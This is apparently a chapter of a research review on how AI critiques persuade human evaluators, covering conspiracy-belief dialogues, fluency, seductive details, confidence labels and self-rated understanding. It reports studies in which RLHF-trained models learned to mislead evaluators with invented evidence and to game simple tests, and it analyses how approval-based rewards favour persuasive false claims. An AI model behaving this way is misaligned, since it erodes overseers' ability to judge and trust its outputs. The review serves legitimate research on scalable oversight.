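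Suppose an evaluator has good reason to be 90% sure that a study is sound, and a critic that objects to 80% of flawed studies and 20% of sound ones objects to it. The odds of a flaw rise from 1:9 to 4:9, so the chance of a flaw rises from 10% to 31%. The evaluator should take the objection seriously but still think the study is probably sound, so refusing to change their mind on the critic's word isn't necessarily stubborn. To become 90% sure of a flaw, they would need evidence that is 81 times as likely if the study is flawed as if it is sound. The critic's verdict alone will rarely be that strong, but an argument the evaluator can check might be.

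### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their reasons for believing it, and then to discuss it with GPT-4, which tried to change their minds. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Until recently, many researchers had thought that a short conversation full of counterevidence could not durably change such firmly held beliefs.

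The dialogue differed from an ordinary correction in many ways, any of which might have persuaded people. The AI system was polite, seemed neutral, knew a great deal and answered each person's own reasons. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed or changed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

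| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI used about half as many words | 13.8 points |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |

Only the last version, in which the AI system argued without evidence, did significantly worse than the standard one. The system mostly turned to stories, analogies and emotional appeals there, and these persuaded few people. The experiment could only detect large differences, of about six or seven points, so tone and apparent neutrality may have smaller effects that it missed. The last version removed several things together, including specific facts, sources and logical arguments, so it's unclear which of them matters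 most.

A second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message written for each person. Among people who chatted about an unrelated topic, it fell by only 1.4. The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect. This is encouraging for written critiques, provided the critic knows why the evaluator believes the work is right.

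An evaluator has to reach a verdict, however, and many participants became less sure without changing sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends measuring changes in confidence (belief shift) separately from changes of side (belief switch). After the full dialogue in the second experiment, 23% of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false. That is a large share for a conspiracy theory, but about three quarters did not switch.

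Deference explains only part of the effect. People with more trust in AI changed their minds more, but the beliefs of those with low trust still shifted by about 11 points. In a separate experiment by Boissin and colleagues, belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

People who give up one false belief do not necessarily get better at spotting the next. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. An AI system then argued for the right answer. Participants who had started out wrong changed their judgement in 81% of conversations. But participants' unaided accuracy on new items, which they saw after each conversation, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

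It isn't clear that the AI caused this decline. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI, so tiredness or boredom might explain it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the AI, did not fall significantly. Still, even a correction that lasts for months may affect only the evaluator's belief about the claim it addressed. An evaluator who accepts the critique of the hospital study may make the same mistake about the next study.

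### The same method with false claims

Even if people respond to facts and reasons, true claims may not have an advantage, because in a conversation people can respond only to what looks like a fact. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 people, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued for or against the theory.

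The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as slightly stronger. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results. The one advantage of true arguments was that they produced large changes more often. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against the theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

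When the standard model was told to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief much less than before, by 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. This was partly because the model sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it could still persuade people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

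Checking each sentence of a critique may therefore not be enough for an evaluator. A false critique of the arthritis clinic could correctly state that arthritis is far more common there than in the town, and that samples from clinics sometimes create false associations, even though the ratio at this clinic is correct.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for it. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. How well false arguments work therefore depends partly on how developers train a model, as well as on how gullible people are.

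The new false beliefs were easy to correct. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But this correction came immediately and from people who knew the truth, while an evaluator who has accepted a false critique may never learn that it was false.

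### Talking people out of the right answer

People who are unsure about a conspiracy theory don't have a firm belief to defend. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested people on quiz questions and paid them for right answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the rest. They got 82.4% right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

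The false arguments led people to give about 15 fewer correct answers in every 100. Participants had not committed to an answer before the conversation, so we can't tell how many had been sure of the right one.

In these results, Claude also seems to have moved people towards whichever answer it defended without making them much better at telling which was right. People working alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a difference of 40 points. With Claude, they went along with its position 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, a difference of 43 points. The comparison is rough because the study scored compliance separately from accuracy.

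People became warier of Claude after they recognised a false argument. When they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). But this can only help evaluators who recognise at least one false argument.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the evaluator's situation. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer, and could change their answers. When participants learned after each conversation whether they were right, a consistently helpful AI adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%.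 Without this feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

True arguments had an advantage over false ones when participants were already very confident in their answers. This suggests that confidence partly protects people from false arguments while leaving them open to true ones. Confident participants may have known more about those questions, in which case telling evaluators to feel more confident wouldn't have the same effect.

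### Two evaluators who are equally sure

When an evaluator is sure the hospital comparison is fair, the critic should first ask why, and then answer that reason directly. If the reason is that both groups come from the same hospital, more detail about the condition's biology won't help, but the short refutation above might. The critic could then ask the question about the other town's hospital, so that the evaluator uses the new idea to make a prediction. Telling a confident evaluator to look things up is riskier, because they may show the same confirmation bias as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers.

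If the evaluator changes their mind, someone should ask them a week later to explain the flaw without looking at the critique. Otherwise the old belief may return before the next study.

Now take an evaluator who is sure that the ratio at the arthritis clinic is correct, and who is right. A false critique could use exactly the same method:

> Everyone at this clinic has confirmed or suspected arthritis, so its patients are very different from people in the town. They are not a fair sample, even though gout does not affect who attends.

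This critique states the evaluator's reason, calls it a mistake and offers another explanation, as a good refutation would, but it doesn't show that the reason is wrong. The clinic's patients do differ from the town's population, and that difference distorts the ratio only if gout affects who attends.

The evaluator has a better chance of noticing this if they write down their verdict and their reason before they open the critique. They can then look for a sentence that contradicts the reason and ask whether they can check it. No sentence in this critique contradicts it, so they should keep their belief. If the critic instead claimed that the clinic turns away some patients with gout, the evaluator would have to look at the clinic's admission rule before deciding. Practice on cases with known answers should also help, since Jones and colleagues' participants learned whom to trust only when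 they got feedback.

No experiment described here compares these two evaluators directly. To do so, researchers would need people equally confident that a piece of work is sound, some rightly and some wrongly. Everyone would read an equally well-written critique. Researchers would then measure discrimination as the share of wrongly confident people who change their minds minus the share of rightly confident people who do.

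## Why do some explanations convince without being correct?

The false critique of the arthritis clinic would probably convince many people. It is short and points to a real difference between the clinic's patients and everyone else. A reader can feel they have understood something, even though the conclusion doesn't follow. That feeling comes partly from the argument and partly from how easy it was to read, and people find it hard to tell the two apart.

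### Ease and belief

People are more inclined to believe a statement that is easy to process, a quality psychologists call fluency. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that this ease can come from the coherence of the argument, but also from having met the claim before or from text in a more readable colour. People notice the ease more than its cause, so they count it in the claim's favour whatever the source.

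Much of the research is about repetition. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later rate a second list that mixes some of those statements with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as more true. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after lowering the estimate to allow for small studies with weak results that probably went unpublished. The effect persists when people have relevant knowledge or a reward for accuracy, though repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), participants saw some statements up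 to 27 times, and belief rose with the number of repetitions.

A critique can accidentally make a claim more convincing by repeating it. If the summary states the flaw, the body argues that it exists and the ending states it again, the evaluator has read the claim three times before judging it.

It is reasonable to trust explanations that read easily, because in ordinary life statements that are easy to read are often true. Suppose half of all explanations are sound, and that 80% of sound explanations read easily but only 40% of unsound ones do. An explanation that reads easily then has a 67% chance of being sound. But if a language model writes fluently whatever it is arguing for, both shares approach 100%, and that chance falls toward 50%, the same as for any explanation.

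According to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, repetition doesn't make statements seem truer if people focus on accuracy when they first read them. This suggests that evaluators should judge each claim as they come to it instead of reading to the end first. The experiments used single statements, though, and a well-written argument might still be more convincing because it is easy to read.

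### Irrelevant neuroscience

Some additions make an explanation more satisfying without improving it. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who knew a fact overestimated how many others knew it, an instance of the curse of knowledge. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that added nothing to either explanation.

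The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with it.

Later experiments support the effect of irrelevant neuroscience text but not of brain images. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that such text raised students' ratings of both good and bad explanations, and that adding brain images made no further difference. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated an earlier experiment on brain images ten times with nearly 2,000 people and found almost no effect.

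Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, tested the neuroscience text again online with 430 people. It raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. Unlike the original study, they found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. If it helps both equally, it works like the persuasive critique in the first section and doesn't change how well people tell good explanations from bad ones.

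Their classroom data show that an irrelevant addition can also make a good explanation look worse. Over several years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Without the brain scans, the good explanation averaged 0.83 and the bad one −0.04. With them, the averages were 0.28 and 0.07. The gap shrank from 0.87 to 0.21, mostly because students rated the good explanation lower. However, the explanations all concerned the same psychological finding, and ratings varied a lot from year to year.

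Length may be part of the appeal. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that people judged longer explanations more satisfying, but Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone did not account for the appeal of neuroscience. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also favour explanations that list more causes or give the phenomenon an empty label.

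Finding an explanation satisfying is different from believing it. The participants knew the findings were real and rated how well someone had explained them. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments confirmed the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience, but it increased people's satisfaction more than it increased how convincing they found an argument. An evaluator who finds a critique satisfying might still ask whether it is true. If they don't, expertise may not be enough to protect them. In the online experiment, some academics with years of experience gave high ratings to explanations that explained nothing.

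### Learning less and believing more

Seductive details are interesting but irrelevant additions to an explanation. In 2020, Narayankripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope combined 58 studies and found that they reduced learning by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner from the middle of a group of 100 to about 37th from the bottom.

This is a different harm from the one in the neuroscience experiments, which measured how good an explanation seemed and not what anyone learned from it. Suppose a critic adds a story about a patient to its explanation of the hospital flaw. The evaluator may remember the patient and forget the admission rule, but the story gives them no new reason to accept the claim. Now suppose a critic adds this sentence to its false critique of the arthritis clinic:

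> Registry-based analyses have repeatedly documented selection effects in rheumatology populations.

The sentence sounds expert and could be true, but it does not show that gout affects who attends this clinic. An evaluator who reads it may learn just as much about sampling and still become more certain of a false conclusion.

Developers can detect the first harm by testing on new cases, but to detect the second they have to put the same addition into both true and false critiques.

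### Explanations and advice from AI systems

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explaining an AI system's advice helps people make better decisions. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but explaining it did not help further, because explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

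Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with language models. They asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims using either a search engine or an explanation from ChatGPT. The two groups were about equally accurate. The group that read explanations was faster but relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing people one explanation for each side reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than people with a search engine.

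Those explanations misled people unintentionally, but Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) had a language model write deceptive ones on purpose and tested them on 589 people judging news headlines. The deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. They also misled people more than a wrong verdict given without an explanation, so the reasons themselves were persuasive. Logically invalid explanations had less effect, which means people were checking the reasoning to some degree.

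Length can also make an explanation more convincing. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when they read its usual explanations, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the explanations expressed as much doubt as the model's internal probabilities implied.

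*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of stated confidence. In the study, 184 people were given 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice came from a script, presented as an AI system, that gave the right answer to ten puzzles. For eight puzzles the label fitted the advice, with high confidence when it was right and low when it was wrong. For seven the labels were reversed, and the other five had medium confidence.

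Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels fitted and by only 2 when they were reversed. Fregosi and colleagues report people's reactions as ratios. Treating these as simple odds gives a rough idea of how often people were swayed:

| | Began wrong, moved to the right answer when advice was right | Began right, left the right answer when advice was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
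| Labels fitted the advice | 65% | 12% | 53 points |
| Labels reversed | 14% | 32% | −18 points |

The difference only approximates how well people told right advice from wrong, because the two columns describe people who started from different answers. Different puzzles also carried different labels, so some of the contrast between labels may come from the puzzles. The contrast is still large, and with reversed labels, wrong advice moved people more often than right advice did.

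The 20-point gain deserves as much caution as the bad result. Participants saw only an answer and a confidence label, without reasons, so the gain shows how useful it is to defer to a source whose labels indicate when it is likely to be wrong. An AI critic with accurate confidence labels would help evaluators reach correct verdicts without teaching them anything about the flaws.

### Training on human approval

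Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of the reward modelling described earlier. RLHF rewards outputs that people seem likely to approve of. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, training can push the model towards giving such answers too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone designing it. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program. Ten university students had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests.

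Training hardly made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The table compares evaluators' mistakes before and after training. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted | All verdicts that were mistaken | Estimated discrimination |
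|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% | 14 → −17 points |
| Reading, general reward | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% | 18 → 4 points |
| Programming | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% | 37 → 9 points |

The last column is an estimate, and here discrimination means the share of right outputs accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. If half the outputs were right, the error rate would be the average of wrong outputs accepted and right outputs rejected, which gives:

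discrimination = 100 − 2 × percentage of mistaken verdicts

The even split is an assumption. By the same arithmetic, discrimination would fall in all three cases if at most about 65% of the outputs were wrong.

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. But the model's arguments changed. Before training, an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, the false arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. In one case the model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Recchia and colleagues' participants had often caught GPT-3.5's mistakes through its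 contradictions, and this kind of training seems to remove that clue.

The programming result is weaker evidence than the reading results that ordinary human ratings cause the problem, because its training signal included the evaluators' weakness by design. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, and it matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

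The models were small and are now old, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The result shows that training models on approval can make people worse evaluators, but not how often this happens with current systems.

### More claims, true or not

Much newer models can out-persuade elite human debaters. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic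 did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching. Claims specific enough to check fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

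Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also had almost no sense of which persuaders were misleading them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

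This is worrying for critiques, because an evaluator may take a long list of specific objections as a sign of a strong case. But the claims were about policy, where there is no answer key, so the results don't measure how well people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. Limiting the AI system also changed the length and speed of its responses as well as its claims, and each change could have had a separate effect. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment on conspiracy theories, GPT-4 was no less persuasive when it used about half as many words, possibly because it was answering each person's own reasons and so needed fewer points to reach one that mattered.

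*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others in which the density of facts in a message contributed more to its persuasiveness than the size of the model or tailoring the message to the person.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to help an evaluator who has to approve or reject a piece of work on the same day.

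### What a reward for acceptance teaches a critic

Suppose developers train a critic by rewarding it whenever an evaluator accepts its claim. Its average reward is:

reward = share of claims that are true × P(accept | claim is true) + share that are false × P(accept | claim is false)

This reward rises when evaluators accept a critic's false claims, even though accepting them lowers discrimination. A critic can therefore increase its reward by making its false claims more convincing, which makes evaluators' verdicts worse.

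The persuasive and informative critiques from the first section show how much the two measures can differ. Evaluators accept 80% of true claims and 70% of false ones with the persuasive critique, compared with 70% and 20% with the informative one. If half the claims are true, average acceptance is 75% for the persuasive critique and 45% for the informative one. Training on acceptance would favour the persuasive critique even if every claim were true, because 80% is more than 70%.

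Developers could instead subtract a point for each accepted false claim. On the same even mix, the persuasive critique would score 5 points per 100 claims and the informative one 25. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues similarly trained their models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. But this scoring requires someone who knows which claims are true, so it works only on flaws that experts can already confirm. Developers would have to hope that what the models learn carries over to flaws nobody can confirm yet.

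Rewarding a critic when evaluators reach correct verdicts doesn't reward it for teaching them, because a critic that is nearly always right can earn almost the full reward from evaluators who just trust it. To reward teaching, developers would have to base the reward on how well evaluators judge new cases without the critic. That takes far more work than counting how often evaluators accept the critic's claims, and the critic might still learn to teach shortcuts that happen to fit the test cases.

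### When the truth has an advantage

True claims should be easier to argue for, because someone defending one can use any relevant fact, while someone defending a false claim has to avoid the facts that contradict it or invent others. Several results fit this. Danry and colleagues found invalid arguments less persuasive. In Väth and colleagues' experiment, people at every level of expertise preferred good explanations to circular ones. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories but hardly affected its case against them. In debates between AI systems, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led human judges to the right answer more often.

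In most of the experiments where truth had little or no advantage, the persuader faced no opponent and the listener checked little. Checking can make a large difference. If an evaluator makes five independent checks, each with a 20% chance of exposing a false claim, the claim survives only 33% of the time. A true claim should survive nearly always. But a critic that chooses what the evaluator looks at can pick checks that a false claim will pass.

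An evaluator who chooses the checks can still be fooled if the critic can predict them. The students who judged programs wrote their own tests, but these were simple and similar to tests the model had learned to pass. Checks help most when the evaluator knows which tests a false claim is likely to fail. In the arthritis clinic example, an evaluator who understands how selection distorts a ratio will know to ask whether having gout makes a person more or less likely to attend. Without that understanding, the evaluator may instead check whether arthritis is more common at the clinic than in the town, find that it is, and accept the false critique with more confidence.

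## How can one tell whether an evaluator has understood a critique?

Asking evaluators whether they understood a critique is quick and needs no answer key, but their answers may not be reliable. An evaluator who accepted the false critique of the arthritis clinic would probably say they had understood it. Psychologists have studied such self-ratings since the 1980s, mostly with students who read several texts, rate how well they understood each one and then take a test. On average, the ratings predict the test results only a little better than guessing would.

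### Predicted and actual scores

Metacomprehension accuracy is how closely people's judgements of their own understanding match their test results. Researchers compute it for one person at a time, as a correlation across several texts, and then average the results. They often use the gamma correlation, which compares the texts two at a time:

gamma = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (pairs in the right order + pairs in the wrong order)

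Suppose an evaluator reads four explanations, rates their understanding of each from 1 to 7, and then answers six questions on each. A pair of explanations is in the right order if the evaluator gave the higher rating to the one on which they scored higher. Ties don't count.

| Explanation | Rating out of 7 | Score out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

The evaluator has A and B in the wrong order, and also C and D. The other four pairs are right, so gamma is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. A perfect judge would get 1, and someone whose ratings had nothing to do with their scores would average 0.

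This evaluator is slightly better than most people. Hildenbrand, Sarmento and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual Overlap Among Texts Impedes Comprehension Monitoring*, put the average correlation between how well adult readers think they understood a text and how well they did at about 0.27, and lower in some contexts. Estimates that include schoolchildren are around 0.24. If we treat 0.27 as a gamma, people put about 64% of pairs of texts in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy also varies widely between people. Chadwick (2023), in *Metacomprehension Accuracy of Health-Related Information*, studied the kind of judgement that patient panels make when they read draft health leaflets and say how well they understood them. Earlier research suggested that the correlation is negative for some readers, who feel surer about the texts they understood less.

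The correlation of 0.27 is low partly because the tests are short. Six questions measure understanding imprecisely, which pulls the correlation towards zero, so people may judge their own understanding better than the figure suggests.

However, gamma doesn't measure overconfidence. If the evaluator had rated every explanation one point higher, gamma would still be 0.33. An evaluator with a gamma of 1 knows which critiques they understood best, but may still wrongly think they understood all of them well enough to give a verdict.

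### Waiting before judging

People can get better at judging their own understanding. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003), in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, had 66 students read six encyclopedia texts of more than a thousand words each. One group wrote five keywords for each text after reading all six, another wrote them immediately after each text, and a third wrote none. Everyone then rated their understanding and took a test.

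The students who had waited before writing keywords judged their understanding much more accurately than the other two groups. All three groups scored about the same on the first test, so the keywords hadn't taught them anything. The students could then choose which texts to reread, and those who had waited were more likely to choose the texts they had rated lowest. They did best on the second test, although they didn't reread significantly more texts than the others.

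The likely reason is that readers still have some of the text in mind immediately after reading, so they can produce keywords even for a text they didn't follow. Later they have to rely on what they have retained. Delaying summaries also helps. In two experiments reported in *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy* (Thiede and Anderson), the correlation was 0.60 and 0.55 for students who wrote summaries after a delay, and 0.28 and 0.23 for students who wrote none. *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?* (Anderson and Thiede, 2008) found that people judged their understanding more by the gist of the text when they summarised it later, and more by its details when they summarised it immediately.

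The average gain is smaller than in these early results. Across 26 comparisons of students with and without such help, the average correlation was 0.41 with help and 0.14 without. The help included delayed summaries and keywords, as well as rereading, drawing concept maps and knowing what the test would be like. The correlation without help is low partly because the comparisons included schoolchildren, and some of those studies found no benefit from delayed keywords.

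Telling people what kind of test to expect may work best, though the differences between methods were not statistically reliable. In the first experiment in Griffin, Wiley and Thiede's *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, some students learned that they would have to draw inferences and saw sample inference questions. Their correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.16 for students told only that there would be a test. Without such guidance, readers tend to think that understanding a text means remembering what was in it.

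An evaluator could easily use both methods. They could find out beforehand that they will have to judge a new study, read the critique, do something else for an hour, and then write down the argument from memory. This should help them decide what to reread. But a correlation of 0.41 still means that about three pairs in ten are in the wrong order, which is too many if the evaluator's own word is the only evidence that they understood.

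### Confidence before and after explaining

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated themselves lower when asked again.

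The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People notice immediately when they can't name a capital, but someone who can use a zipper may never have discovered that they can't explain how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. An evaluator could similarly know to reject the study after reading the hospital critique, but not know how the admission rule produces the gap.

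The wording of the question therefore matters. Evaluators can easily say yes to "Do you understand the critique?" A more specific question, such as "Do you understand how the admission rule makes A look rarer among patients with B?", is likely to get more cautious answers, although a cautious answer can also be wrong.

If an evaluator becomes less confident after explaining a critique, that doesn't necessarily mean they have found a gap in this particular argument. They may just feel more ignorant in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found, in three preregistered studies, that explaining one thing made people less sure about unrelated things too. For example, after trying to explain how a zipper works, people said they knew less about how snow forms. Somebody therefore has to read the evaluator's explanation to find the gap.

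### Learning more and feeling it less

Self-ratings are particularly misleading for comparing ways of teaching. Shana Carpenter and colleagues (2013) showed students one of two short recorded lectures with the same content. The speaker either spoke smoothly and looked at the camera or hesitated and read from notes. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember much more than the other group did, but remembered about the same amount.

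*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished lectures with active teaching, in which students work on problems themselves, in large introductory physics courses. Students learned more from active teaching but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, those who heard the lecture agreed more strongly that they had learned a great deal and that they wished all their physics courses were taught that way. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same results.

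Louis Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". The experiment compared two ways of teaching, so it doesn't show that students who feel they understand usually don't. When one person judges how well they understood several texts, those judgements usually correlate positively with their actual understanding, a correlation known as metacomprehension accuracy. Still, if developers choose between two styles of critique by asking evaluators which taught them more, they could easily choose the worse one.

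*Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a similar pattern in students' feelings. In courses with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. But the reversal doesn't happen everywhere. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, found that students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The paper suggests that these older students may have been better at judging their own learning, or that the subject being taught may have made the difference.

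In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty recommend telling students that struggling is a sign of deep learning. That is good advice when the material is correct. But an evaluator may be struggling because the critique makes no sense, so they shouldn't treat the struggle as evidence for the critique.

### After using AI

Evidence on how well people judge their own understanding after using AI is still limited and mixed. In the Turkish school trial by Bastani and colleagues, pupils who did worse on the exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Their situation resembles the evaluator's because they had to take the exam without the AI system.

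In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants scored about three points higher than people normally do without help, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. Participants were estimating how well they had done with ChatGPT, so the result concerns their performance more than their understanding.

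Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) found less of an illusion. Participants learned about a practical topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web search, then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used the language model wrote shorter, more generic advice and felt they had learned less. So people can sometimes tell that they have learned little from an easy answer.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) argues that the problem will grow as AI makes information easier to get, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up. They may also mistake a trusted source's shallow explanation for a deep one. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but the second mistake seems quite likely with a critic that is usually right.

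### Tests that agreement can't pass

One alternative to self-rating is to have the evaluator teach the point back to someone. This resembles explaining material in order to learn it, which has had mixed results. Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction*, reviewed experiments in which people explained material to an absent or imaginary audience, often on video. Compared with people who had only studied, those who explained did much better on later tests in some experiments, no differently in others, and worse in a few.

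Teaching back is a useful test because the listener can find out what the evaluator has misunderstood. An evaluator who says "hospital patients are sicker, so the comparison is unfair" has missed the point, and a listener who knows the subject will notice at once. The listener can also ask what would happen if the hospital admitted people by lottery. Without such questions, an evaluator with a good memory could pass by repeating the critique. A lenient listener may also give a fluent evaluator credit for steps missing from the explanation.

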